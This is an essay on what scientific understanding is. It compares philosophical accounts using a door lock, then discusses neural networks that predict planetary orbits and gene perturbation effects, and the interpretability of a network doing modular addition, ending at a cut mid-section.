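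Lawson had told the second group to think about what the chain does and how a person steers, but the hint didn't help. The group did worse than the first, largely because it included a higher proportion of women, and among non-experts women made about three times as many mistakes as men. One participant remarked, "I did not think long enough about the front wheel turning". Someone who had asked what would happen to the chain when the front wheel turned could have ruled out the most common mistake without remembering what a bicycle looks like.

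Lawson's study tests memory as well as understanding. When she let another 58 non-experts look at a real bicycle as they drew, only 16 per cent made a mistake, not reliably different from the experts' rate. Some people in the other groups might have correctly predicted the effect of removing the chain if they had had a bicycle in front of them. Lawson didn't ask them to predict anything, so her results show that many people can't reconstruct the mechanism from memory, but not that they couldn't reason about it if they saw it.

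Their ratings of their own knowledge hardly changed. The first group averaged 4.6 out of 7 before the task and 4.5 after it, although nearly half had just drawn a bicycle that wouldn't work properly. People with higher ratings tended to make fewer mistakes, but the connection was fairly weak.

Misunderstanding a mechanism can also lead people to act on wrong predictions. Lawson cites Don Norman's observation that people often turn a thermostat all the way up to heat a room quickly. This would work if the thermostat controlled how hard the boiler ran, as a tap controls the flow of water. But a thermostat with a two-metal strip only switches the boiler on and off, so a cold room reaches 19 degrees no faster with the dial at 30 than at 20.

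### Four accounts of understanding, and a lock

Several philosophers think that understanding something means being able to do certain things with what one knows. Their accounts are easier to compare if we apply them to one device, such as an ordinary door lock. It has a metal plug that turns inside a fixed housing. Five holes run from the housing down into the plug, and each contains two stacked pins and a spring that pushes them down. Without a key, each top pin sits partly in the housing and partly in the plug, so the plug can't turn. The right key lifts each pair until the join between the two pins is level with the edge of the plug. No pin then crosses the edge, so the plug can turn.

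Suppose the edge is 10 millimetres above the point where the bottom pins rest when there is no key. The plug turns only if, at every hole,

height of key + length of bottom pin = 10

Maya has taken her lock apart and found that the bottom pins are 4, 6, 5, 7 and 3 millimetres long. Her key must therefore be 6, 4, 5, 3 and 7 millimetres high at the five holes. What must she be able to do to count as understanding why the key opens the lock?

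Stephen Grimm thinks that understanding why something happens involves grasping how it depends on something else, which lets a person anticipate how changing that other thing would affect it. On this account, Maya should be able to say what would happen if she filed a millimetre off the key at the middle hole. The sum there would be 4 + 5 = 9, so the top pin would hang a millimetre into the plug and jam it. She should also know that a thin coat of red paint on the key would make no difference.

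Alison Hills expects more of people who understand why something is so. On her account, they can, at least to some extent, follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can also infer the fact from the reason for it, and the reason from the fact, including in similar cases that nobody has explained to them. If a neighbour's lock has bottom pins of 5, 5, 4, 6 and 7 millimetres, Maya should be able to work out that its key is 5, 5, 6, 4 and 3 millimetres high. If the neighbour's key stops working after a locksmith swaps the first and third bottom pins, she should be able to say why. The pin and key heights now add up to 9 millimetres at the first hole and 11 at the third, instead of 10, so a top pin reaches into the plug at the first hole and a bottom pin sticks out of it at the third.

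Henk de Regt calls a scientific theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, someone familiar with the theory that gases consist of moving molecules can see that heating a gas in a sealed container makes the molecules hit the walls harder, which raises the pressure. If we extend the idea to locks, Maya should be able to see, without measuring anything, that a key which wears down will eventually let the top pins catch in the plug. She should also see that a copy of the worn key won't work, but a new key cut to the original heights will.

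In *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski treat understanding as the ability to make correct what-if inferences. The more of these inferences a person can make, and the more precise they are, the more that person understands. Maya's confidence is irrelevant on this view, and they cite Rozenblit and Keil's experiments as evidence that such confidence is often misplaced. They add that some inferences are more important than others. Without this qualification, Maya could keep improving her understanding indefinitely by thinking of more paint colours that would make no difference.

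These accounts can disagree about the same person. A locksmith who can repair any lock by feel but can't put the method into words would pass Grimm's test by anticipating the effects of changes, but would fail part of Hills's. Ylikoski accepts successful repair and correct prediction as ways of showing understanding, but also requires scientists to be able to state what they know.

None of them requires Maya to answer every question about the lock. A burglar can pick a lock like hers by turning the plug gently while pushing the pins up one pair at a time. This works because the holes never line up perfectly, so one pair takes the strain before the others. When the burglar lifts the join in that pair to the edge of the plug, the plug turns slightly and keeps the top pin from dropping back. If the holes did line up, all five pairs would jam together and the method would fail. Maya can't work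 this out from her rule about heights and lengths. She understands less about locks than somebody who can, but she may still understand why her key works and her neighbour's doesn't.

### Knowing the explanation

Kareem Khalifa argued in 2012 that understanding requires no special abilities, only knowledge of facts and ordinary logical reasoning. If Maya knows how the pins block the plug, and that the height and the length must add up to 10, she can answer the question about filing the key just by adding, which she could do before she saw the lock.

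Michael Strevens also ties understanding to explanation. He thinks that understanding a phenomenon means grasping a correct explanation of it. By "grasping" he means something more direct than knowing that the explanation is true, so unlike Khalifa, he doesn't reduce understanding to ordinary knowledge.

The usual objection to the knowledge account is Duncan Pritchard's example of a father who tells his young child that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The child believes him and knows why the house burned down, but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Most philosophers who discuss the case think the child doesn't understand why the house burned down, and many attribute this to missing abilities, such as being able to say whether switching off the electricity would have prevented the fire.

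Khalifa can reply that the child knows too little. Someone who also knew that electricity flows through the wires, that damaged wires can get very hot, and that hot wires can set wood alight could easily answer the question about the switch. To refute Khalifa, we would need a person who knows the whole explanation and reasons normally, yet can't answer any what-if questions, and such a person is hard to describe convincingly.

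Emily Sullivan defended a similar position by arguing that people already need the abilities on Hills's list to know propositions. Morita replied that this confuses the abilities a person needs beforehand with those they gain. In Morita's view, a person gains new cognitive abilities by coming to understand why something is so, but not by merely coming to know a proposition. Morita is right about the child. But the rule Maya learns, that the sum must be 10, is a proposition, and learning it enables her to answer many questions she couldn't answer before. Morita's contrast between knowing and understanding works better for isolated facts than for a full explanation.

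A better reply to Khalifa is that using an explanation takes more than logic. Before Maya can apply her rule to a worn key, she has to recognise that wear makes the key lower and that this is what matters. Telling her so would give her another proposition, but she would need the same skill for the next case, such as a key with chewing gum on it. No list of propositions could include every application in advance. Khalifa could call this ordinary reasoning too, but then both sides agree that people need the ability and disagree only about how ordinary it is.

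Lawson describes a mistake of her own that shows how someone can know the relevant facts and still fail to predict what will happen. She had known for years that diving weight belts were heavy, and that her own was adjusted so that she only just floated in her diving suit. On a diving trip, she offered to fetch three people's belts from a boat in a harbour. She put on her own, took another in each hand, slipped into the water and sank. She reached a ladder only after dropping the two spare belts.

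Both sides can accommodate this story. Defenders of the knowledge account can say that Lawson knew the explanation but didn't think of it. On an ability account, she would presumably have given the right answer if somebody had asked what would happen, so she had the ability but didn't use it. The requirement can therefore only be that people could predict correctly if they considered the question, not that they always do.

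### Memorising every answer

A person can recite an explanation without understanding it. Khalifa, Islam and colleagues (2022) report in *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* that virtually all philosophers accept this, and that they widely attribute the missing understanding to a lack of significant reasoning abilities. If Maya had only memorised the sentence about joins and edges, asking her one question about a filed key would show that she didn't understand it.

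The flaw is harder to identify in somebody who has also memorised the answers to the what-if questions. If the key can be 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 millimetres high at each of the five holes, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible keys. The bottom pins can have the same five lengths, so there are also 3,125 ways to fill the lock, and 9,765,625 combinations of key and lock. If Leo had an exceptional memory and learned which of these combinations turn, he would answer as accurately as Maya, and perhaps faster.

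In practice, new questions would show that Leo is relying on a list, which is useless if somebody drills a sixth hole or removes all the top pins. Maya can see that a sixth pair of pins adds another way for a wrong key to fail, and that without the top pins, a screwdriver could turn the plug as long as it didn't push any bottom pin past the edge. This favours Hills's account, which explicitly requires people to deal with new cases. It is also why Gurushankar and Grover limited memory in their definition of reverse engineering.

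But we could imagine that Leo has memorised an answer for every change anybody will ever think of. Nobody could learn such a list, but it creates a problem for the view that understanding is only giving the right answers. Ylikoski calls understanding a behavioural concept and allows any basis for the ability, provided the performance is correct, so on that view it is hard to deny that Leo understands the lock. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski could reply that understanding requires *inferences*, and that Leo only remembers. That seems right, but then how Leo arrives at his answers matters as well as whether they are correct.

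One response is to treat the answers as evidence of understanding rather than as understanding itself. In *Understanding With Models*, Verreault-Julien classes Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's account as evaluative, which would make it an account of how to judge whether people understand, not of what understanding is. Leo would then pass a good test for the wrong reason, like a pupil who has seen the exam paper. He lacks the connection between the answers. Maya's 9,765,625 answers all depend on one rule, so if she found that the edge of the plug was really at 11 millimetres, she could correct them all at once, whereas Leo would have to learn a new list.

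### Answering with a computer

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski think that understanding need not belong to a person alone. Their example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of people live on the squares of a checkerboard. People move to an empty square if too few of their neighbours are of their own kind. The groups will clearly separate if everyone wants to be in the majority, but the result is much harder to foresee if people only want to avoid being in a very small minority, because each move changes both the neighbourhood that someone leaves and the one they join.

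Researchers who simulated where people choose to live found that groups separate even when people are content with only a third of their neighbours being like them. Few people could have worked this out in their heads. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski argue that the modeller and the model make the inferences together, so the two together understand segregation. In their view, science aims to increase what people can collectively infer about the world, and it matters little whether the reasoning happens in anyone's brain.

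This is a sensible way to describe science, but it gives an odd result when applied to everyone with a computer. Suppose Nina knows nothing about locks but has an app that correctly shows whether the plug will turn when she enters the lengths of the pins and the heights of the key. Together, Nina and the app can answer all the questions that Leo memorised. It would be strange to say that Nina herself understands the lock, just as it was strange to say that someone with only the perfect simulator understood the microprocessor. She also fails de Regt's test, because she can't foresee any consequence without running the app.

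Kuorikoski and Ylikoski offer a partial answer by distinguishing understanding a model from understanding the world with it. To understand a model, a person must know how its results change when its assumptions change, be able to adapt it to new situations, and judge which parts matter most. Nina can discover how the results change, one case at a time, but she can't do much else. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski also propose measuring what an aid contributes by comparing the correct inferences people can make with and without it. By that measure, Nina contributes almost nothing for most questions about the lock.

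People in Nina's position may not notice this. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people tend to think they know what they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that such illusions will increase as access gets easier. Lawson's participants who could look at a real bicycle were in a similar position, since most drew it correctly but might not have done so without seeing it.

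A person can understand a device, however, and still need help with a calculation about it. Suppose the parts of a cheap lock fit so loosely that it accepts a key that is up to a millimetre too high or too low at each hole. Maya can see that more keys will open it, but she may need Nina's app, or a pencil, to find out how many. If the lock has the same pins as hers, the key can have any of three heights at each of the first three holes and either of two heights at each of the others, so 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 keys will open it instead of one. Nina could get the same number by adjusting the app and trying all 3,125 keys, but she would have no reason to expect more than one to work.

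## Neural networks that predict orbits and cell responses

A neural network can give correct answers to people who have no idea how it reaches them, much like Nina's app for the lock. The network is a long formula with dozens to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program feeds it examples and adjusts the parameters until its answers come close to the correct ones. Nobody writes down a mechanism, and researchers usually can't find one by inspecting the finished parameters.

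Such networks can predict the orbits of planets that nobody disturbs and, less reliably, how cells respond when somebody changes their genes.

### A network that learned orbits but not gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law of gravity. They used a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets moving according to Newton's laws. The network received only positions, recorded weekly in about half of the systems and every six months in the rest. The researchers turned these positions into sequence items by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometres wide.

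The network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in planets' positions in new solar systems. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of what it would be if one assumed the planets stayed still.

The researchers then asked for something the network had not practised. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its star is

force = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

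where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Anyone who uses this law to predict orbits can also work out the force on a planet at any point. Vafa and colleagues gave the network the true forces at 1 per cent of the points on our own solar system's orbits and trained it a little further to give the forces everywhere else. Researchers call this extra training fine-tuning. The network's answers were poor.

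In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to give the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used a program that searches for a short formula to fit the network's outputs. They did this for five samples of systems, and the program found a different formula for each. In one formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three of the five left out the distance.

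To check that the test could be passed, Vafa and colleagues also tried a very simple method. It used the true masses, positions and velocities, and estimated each force from the two most similar known cases. From these estimates, the program recovered Newton's law in all five samples. They concluded that the network behaves as if it relies on rules of thumb that work for particular tasks and don't carry over to others.

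### Ptolemy's circles

The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* compares the network to Ptolemy's astronomy. In the second century, Ptolemy calculated the planets' positions by modelling each one as moving round a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre moves round the Earth on a larger circle. Astronomers used his model for more than a thousand years.

Ptolemy's circles work because the Earth and Mars both orbit the sun, which he didn't know. Mars's position as seen from the Earth is its position relative to the sun minus the Earth's position relative to the sun. If both orbits were perfect circles, Mars's motion as seen from the Earth would combine a large circle that takes 687 days, which is Mars's own orbit, with a smaller one that takes a year, which is the Earth's. The small circles that Ptolemy gave Mars, Jupiter and Saturn were all synchronised with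 the sun, but his model doesn't explain why.

An astronomer who knows that the small circles come from the Earth's motion can predict how the planets would appear to move from somewhere else. From Jupiter, for example, Saturn's small circle would take about 12 years, because Jupiter takes that long to go round the sun. A follower of Ptolemy would need decades of observations of Saturn from Jupiter to fit new circles.

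An essay in The Transmitter argues that the advantage of Newton's theory was compression, since one law covers every orbit as well as falling apples and the tides. The essay also claims that accuracy barely improved when Newton's theory replaced Ptolemy's, which is doubtful because tables based on Kepler's ellipses were already much more accurate than older tables. But the point about compression doesn't depend on the claim about accuracy.

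### Was it a fair test?

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to calling the orbit network a "foundation model", a term for large models that learn from huge amounts of data and have many uses. The objection is reasonable, since this network had 109 million parameters and was trained only on orbits. Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the test on three chatbots from 2025, which also did badly, but they hadn't told the chatbots that the numbers were forces.

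A more technical objection is that the network can't infer a planet's mass from its orbit, although the force depends on that mass. In the simulations, the planets don't pull on one another and are too light to move the star noticeably, so a heavy planet follows the same path as a light one. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and it did no better. Still, the simple method that passed the test had received the masses directly. The missing masses might explain some of the network's errors, but not why three formulas leave out the distance, which the network could have computed from the positions.

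The network had not learned Newton's law, but it may not have learned five separate laws instead. The search program always returns some short formula, however badly it fits, so the five formulas might be poor summaries of one complicated function.

Another limitation, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledged, is that researchers have to choose in advance which theory to test for. If the network fails the test for Newton's theory, researchers still don't know what it does instead. It might work like Kepler, who predicted orbits from ellipses without knowing the law of gravity.

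### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the bins. At the start of training, the network represents each bin by an unrelated list of random numbers, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the original network had learned this only roughly. It could hardly have calculated forces without reliable distances.

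They trained new networks on the coordinates themselves. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity, but adding random noise to the earlier positions during training largely fixed this. The number of earlier positions a network could use affected what it learned. When it could use 100, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal values almost perfectly, but the forces less accurately. The reverse was true when it could use only two.

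Two positions are enough to predict the next one if the network takes account of gravity, because for short time steps

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet circles its star at a distance of 1, in units where its acceleration there is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. The planet is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one time step ago. Gravity pulls it towards the star at (0, 0), so its acceleration is (−1, 0). The next position is therefore (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199), or (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

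The difference between the two methods would matter if a collision knocked the planet onto a new orbit. The rule above would need only two positions from after the collision. A network that fitted an ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one until all 100 came from the new orbit. Liu and colleagues expect networks that represent forces to work better in unfamiliar situations generally, though they call this speculation.

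On undisturbed orbits, however, the networks that used more positions and fitted ellipses predicted more accurately. Anyone choosing by accuracy alone would therefore have rejected the network that represents forces. Liu and colleagues concluded that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a model of how the world works.

Their Newtonian network may not be as Newtonian as its name suggests. Rearranging the rule gives the acceleration from three successive positions, so any network that accurately predicts the next position from the last two has enough information to calculate the force. Finding the force inside the network therefore doesn't prove that the network used it to make the prediction. All the training orbits also had the same star, so the network couldn't learn how a heavier star would affect an orbit. Research described by IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, included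 stronger, causal tests. It found that a transformer trained on oscillating systems used the matrix exponential, a standard mathematical tool that physicists also use for these systems.

### Predicting the effects of changing genes

A cell makes RNA copies of its genes, and the amount of RNA from a gene, called its expression, indicates how active the gene is. In an experiment called Perturb-seq, biologists turn a chosen gene up or down in each of many thousands of cells. They measure the RNA in every cell and identify which gene they changed in it. Measuring a cell destroys it, so they can't compare the same cell before and after the change. Instead, they compare cells with a particular change to cells with none.

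These data come from interventions, unlike the orbit data. But no laboratory could try every combination, since the roughly 20,000 human genes that code for proteins form about 200 million pairs. Researchers therefore train networks to predict the results of experiments they haven't done. GEARS, for example, uses known relationships between genes, and *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reported that it outperformed the alternatives. Other groups take foundation models trained on measurements from millions of cells and fine-tune them on perturbation experiments.

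The obvious rule to compare these networks with is addition. Suppose the expression of gene C is 5 in unchanged cells, on a scale where each extra unit means twice as much RNA. Turning up gene A raises it to 7, and turning up gene B raises it to 6. The additive rule assumes that the two effects simply combine, so it predicts that turning up both will give

7 + 6 − 5 = 8

A alone quadruples the RNA from gene C and B alone doubles it, so together they should multiply it by eight. If the measured result is clearly different, biologists say that A and B interact.

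| Expression of C with both genes turned up | Change from 5 | Name for the result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +3 | Additive |
| 6.5 | +1.5 | Buffering |
| 9 | +4 | Synergistic |
| 4 | −1 | Opposite |

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared this rule with seven deep networks, five of them foundation models. They used data from an experiment in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes in human cancer cells. They trained the networks on all the single-gene changes and half of the pairs, then tested them on the other half. Every network made substantially larger errors than the additive rule, which used no data about pairs.

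The additive rule can't predict interactions, and none of the networks found them better than a rule that nothing ever changes. Interactions were uncommon, at about 5,000 of a possible 124,000. The no-change rule does surprisingly well, presumably because it always predicts less change than the additive rule does, and buffering is much more common than synergy. The networks also mostly predicted buffering, and were seldom right when they predicted synergy.

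The researchers also tested the networks on single genes that had not been perturbed in the training data. No network consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average of all the changes in the training data. The best method was a linear model trained on perturbations in a different type of cell. Training on millions of cells from general collections helped only slightly. We might expect this if those data mostly show which genes are active together, not what happens when somebody changes one.

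Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues acknowledged that their study used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, and included some perturbations that might not have worked. But Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found that a simple method outperformed the best deep networks, and *Systema* reported that simple averages did about as well as established methods on ten datasets.

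Predicting the average response can work well because many perturbations affect cells in similar ways. If almost every perturbation raises a certain gene's expression by about 2 units, and the effect of a particular perturbation differs from that by only 0.3 units, the average is close to correct without any information about which gene the biologists changed.

### The contest in late 2026

Some networks have since beaten the additive rule. Stańczak and Niazi (2026) report in *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* that the model TxPert, published in May 2026, did so for new single changes, new combinations and new cell types. TxPert uses a large map of known relations between genes. Another network, STATE, reportedly predicts responses in unfamiliar cells better than simple rules.

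However, no method performs best in every setting. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, tested 13 methods on 25 datasets and found none that consistently predicted responses in new cell types. Fine-tuned foundation models still underestimated synergy. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported that a method without a neural network did at least as well as deep ones on four datasets. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, describes it as unresolved whether foundation models or simple rules perform better.

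The result also depends on how researchers measure success. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the correlation between predicted and actual expression was usually above 0.95. But the match was closest when the perturbation had little effect, since a method can then score well by predicting that the cell stays the same. When they scored only the change in expression, the methods did better on perturbations with large effects.

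Stańczak and Niazi searched for a study that had fairly tested whether including biochemical mechanism improves a model's predictions, by comparing a model that contains known biochemical rules with an equally large one that doesn't. They found none. TxPert's map indicates which genes are related, but it doesn't include equations for how their products react. Stańczak and Niazi proposed an experiment that would compare those two kinds of model and a third with its biochemical connections scrambled. If the scrambled model predicted as well as the unscrambled one, the correct connections couldn't be the reason the unscrambled model succeeded.

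### If a cell model were always right

Suppose researchers build a network that correctly predicts how any genetic change affects the expression of every gene, but nobody can explain how it does so. Doctors could use it to look for treatments, and for that purpose they might not care how it worked. The Transmitter concedes that the public would probably be satisfied with accurate predictions that led to new drugs.

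Biologists could also use the network to investigate the mechanism. Suppose turning up gene A raises the expression of gene C, and turning up gene B does too. If the network predicts that A loses this effect when B is off, but B keeps it when A is off, then A probably acts on C through B. Geneticists use the same reasoning with living cells, and the network would save them months of laboratory work. They would still have to decide which of the many possible combinations to try. If the network predicted only RNA, they would also need other experiments to find the proteins that carry A's effect to B.

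It would also be hard to know that the network was always right. Researchers could check some of its predictions in the laboratory, but not all 200 million pairs, let alone larger combinations. The orbit network's success with positions was a poor guide to how well it would do with forces. So even people who care only about the predictions have a practical reason to want the mechanism, because, as Craver argues, it helps them see when a regularity will fail.

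### Can the network itself understand?

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposed a definition of understanding that applies to machines as well as people. Under it, a system understands a property of something to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the thing.
- The model tracks the property without merely memorising it.
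- Stable rules connect the model to the thing, such as the rule that turns a planet's position into an input for the network.
- The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

Freeborn separates tracking from memorising partly by compression. A hypothesis compresses data if stating the hypothesis and whatever else is needed to reconstruct the data takes less space than listing the data. A table of 1,000 positions for one planet contains 2,000 coordinates. With Newton's law, we can replace them with six numbers: the star's mass, two each for the planet's starting position and velocity, and the time between observations. For a million planets, the table has 2 billion numbers, while the Newtonian description has 6 million and the same one-line law.

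The orbit network seems to pass this test too, though much less impressively. Its training data contained 20 billion items, about 180 for each of its parameters, so it can't have stored them all separately. On Freeborn's account, it can therefore count as understanding something about the positions of planets, even though it hasn't learned the law of gravity.

Freeborn also suggests testing for memorisation by changing things that shouldn't matter. If we turn a whole solar system through 90 degrees, the network's predictions should turn with it and be just as accurate. Woodward's what-if questions, by contrast, are mostly about changes that do matter. A network that forecasts storms from barometer readings might pass Freeborn's test but fail if somebody moved the barometer's needle. Freeborn mentions a stricter, causal kind of understanding that would exclude such a network, but leaves it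 for others to develop. The imaginary cell network would do well even by this stricter standard, because it would correctly predict the effects of interventions on genes.

Freeborn doubts that networks usually reach the scientific ideal of explaining many different things with a few explicit principles. Their understanding tends to be "fractured", a patchwork of regularities that each hold only in some cases. Once a patchwork makes few errors, training does little to replace it with a single rule.

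A small experiment on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars illustrates the difference. Freeborn first trained a network to predict Mars's position in the sky directly from the date. It matched the observations but gave no value for the shape of the orbit. A version with elliptical orbits built in estimated the orbit's eccentricity (how far it is from a circle) at 0.096, compared with the modern value of about 0.093. But as Freeborn admits, that version started with much of what Kepler had to discover.

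### A principle that people can use

The Transmitter argues that a theory provides understanding because it is compressed enough for us to work out its consequences in our heads. A neural network doesn't have to be that compact, so it can predict accurately without helping us reason in this way. By this standard, having a perfect network model of a cell would not be enough to understand the cell.

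This doesn't contradict Freeborn, whose account is about what the network understands. Somebody could accept that the cell network understands cells in Freeborn's sense and still say that the biologists who use it don't. The remaining disagreement is over whether the network's success is enough for science, and it isn't enough if the aim is for people to be able to reason about cells.

But a principle can be compact and usable without giving people a mechanistic understanding. The additive rule is compact enough for anyone to apply in their head, and in 2025 it predicted the effects of pairs better than seven deep networks did. Yet somebody who knows only this rule doesn't know how one gene affects another and can't tell which pairs will break it.

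To predict that, they need to know something about the parts. Suppose genes A and B each produce a protein that switches on gene C, and either protein alone is enough to switch it on fully. Turning up A or B alone raises C's expression from 5 to 7. The additive rule predicts 7 + 7 − 5 = 9 for both together. A biologist who knows about the switch will predict 7, because C is already fully on. They can also predict that removing the switch will stop both A and B from affecting C.

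## A small network that learned modular addition

Researchers can hope to describe everything that happens in a very small neural network, which nobody can yet do for a cell. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do modular addition, worked out from its parameters how it reached the answers, and tested their account by removing and replacing parts of the network. Other researchers have since disagreed about how such networks do modular addition, and about whether tests of this kind can identify one correct explanation.

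### Adding on a clock face

A meeting that starts at 10 o'clock and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. This is addition modulo 12, in which we divide the ordinary sum by 12 and keep the remainder. On a clock face with 0 in place of 12, each number corresponds to an angle, in steps of 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. These angles add up to 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30 degrees, the angle for 1.

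Nanda and colleagues' network adds modulo 113, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. They trained it on 30 per cent of these. At first it only memorised them, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data it began to get nearly all the other sums right. It must have learned something more general than a list of answers.

According to Nanda and colleagues, it had learned to use angles:

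1. The network represents each number as a point on several circles, using the cosine and sine of its angle. The step from one number to the next is different on each circle. The trained network mainly used five, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113 of a full turn. As the number increases, each coordinate rises and falls like a wave.
2. On each circle, it combines the coordinates of the two numbers, a and b, to get the coordinates of their sum. If w is the angle of one step, then
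cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. It gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct answer.
4. It adds up the scores from all the circles and chooses the answer with the highest total.

We can compute 10 + 3 modulo 12 this way with two circles, a slow one with steps of 30 degrees and a fast one with steps of 150 degrees. On the slow circle, 10 has a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.87, and 3 has a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. The sum has a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock.

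| Possible answer | Slow wave | Fast wave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 11 or 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 or 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 9 or 5 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 8 or 6 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 7 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The slow wave alone would give the correct answer the highest score, but only by a small margin, since 0 and 2 score 0.87. With 113 numbers the margin would be much smaller, because the slowest possible wave gives the correct answer a score of 1 and its neighbours 0.998. Adding faster waves widens the margin, because the waves all peak together only at the correct answer.

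### What happened when researchers removed the waves

If this account is right, damaging the five waves should make the network perform worse, and damaging anything else should not. Nanda and colleagues measured performance by the network's loss, which is close to zero when the network assigns nearly all the probability to the correct answers. An untrained network that assigned equal probability to all 113 answers would have a loss of 4.73.

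| Change to the network | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one of the five waves from the final scores | Harm | Loss rose significantly for each of the five |
| Remove any other single wave | No harm | No harm |
| Remove everything except the five waves | No harm | Loss fell by 70% |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas made of waves | Little harm | Loss rose by 3%, with no effect on accuracy |
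| Remove the five waves' coordinates from the neurons' activity | Failure | Loss rose to 5.27 |

These results are strong evidence that the answers come from the five waves, but weaker evidence about step 2, because a network that computed the coordinates of the sum another way might respond similarly to most of these changes.

The account also helped explain why the network improved suddenly. By removing the waves at different stages of training, Nanda and colleagues found that the network was already developing them between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while it still got most new sums wrong. Its answers improved later, when it lost what it had memorised. But the researchers could not predict when this would happen, much as biologists who understand how *E. coli* uses citrate could not have predicted when this ability would evolve.

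### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that some did step 2 differently. They called Nanda and colleagues' procedure the clock and the alternative the pizza.

The clock has to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b. A transformer can do this with attention, the component that controls how much each item in a sequence affects the others. When Zhong and colleagues kept attention constant, the network could not multiply the coordinates this way and seemed to average the two points instead.

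On the slow circle, the point halfway between 10 and 3 is at about (0.25, 0.07), in the direction of 15 degrees. The points halfway between 0 and 1, between 11 and 2, and between every other pair that adds up to 1 are on the same line through the centre. Doubling the line's angle gives 30 degrees, the position of 1, which is the correct answer. The region closest to each such line consists of two opposite slices, which is where the name "pizza" comes from.

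This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The point halfway between 10 and 4 is the centre, and so is the point halfway between 1 and 7, although the sums are 2 and 8. A network can compensate by using several circles, since numbers almost opposite on one needn't be opposite on another.

The two procedures can therefore give the same answers until someone removes circles. With one circle left, the constant-attention network got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for particular differences between a and b, as the pizza account predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right. The network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles, and its results with one circle did not depend on the difference between a and b.

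Later work found less difference between the two types of network. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared 703 trained networks of each type and examined two that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both types, the neurons mostly received a wave in *a* added to a wave in *b*, as in the pizza. They concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They called the two types nearly the same, not identical. Zhong and colleagues had found that the final scores of their two networks depended to very different degrees on the difference between *a* and *b*.

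*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argued that the clock and the pizza are both versions of a single, more abstract procedure. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each wave similarly narrows the answer down to a group of numbers, and only the correct answer is in all the groups. If the clock and the pizza are versions of the same procedure, the dispute is partly about how much detail an account of the network should include.

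### How neurons that only add can find the sum

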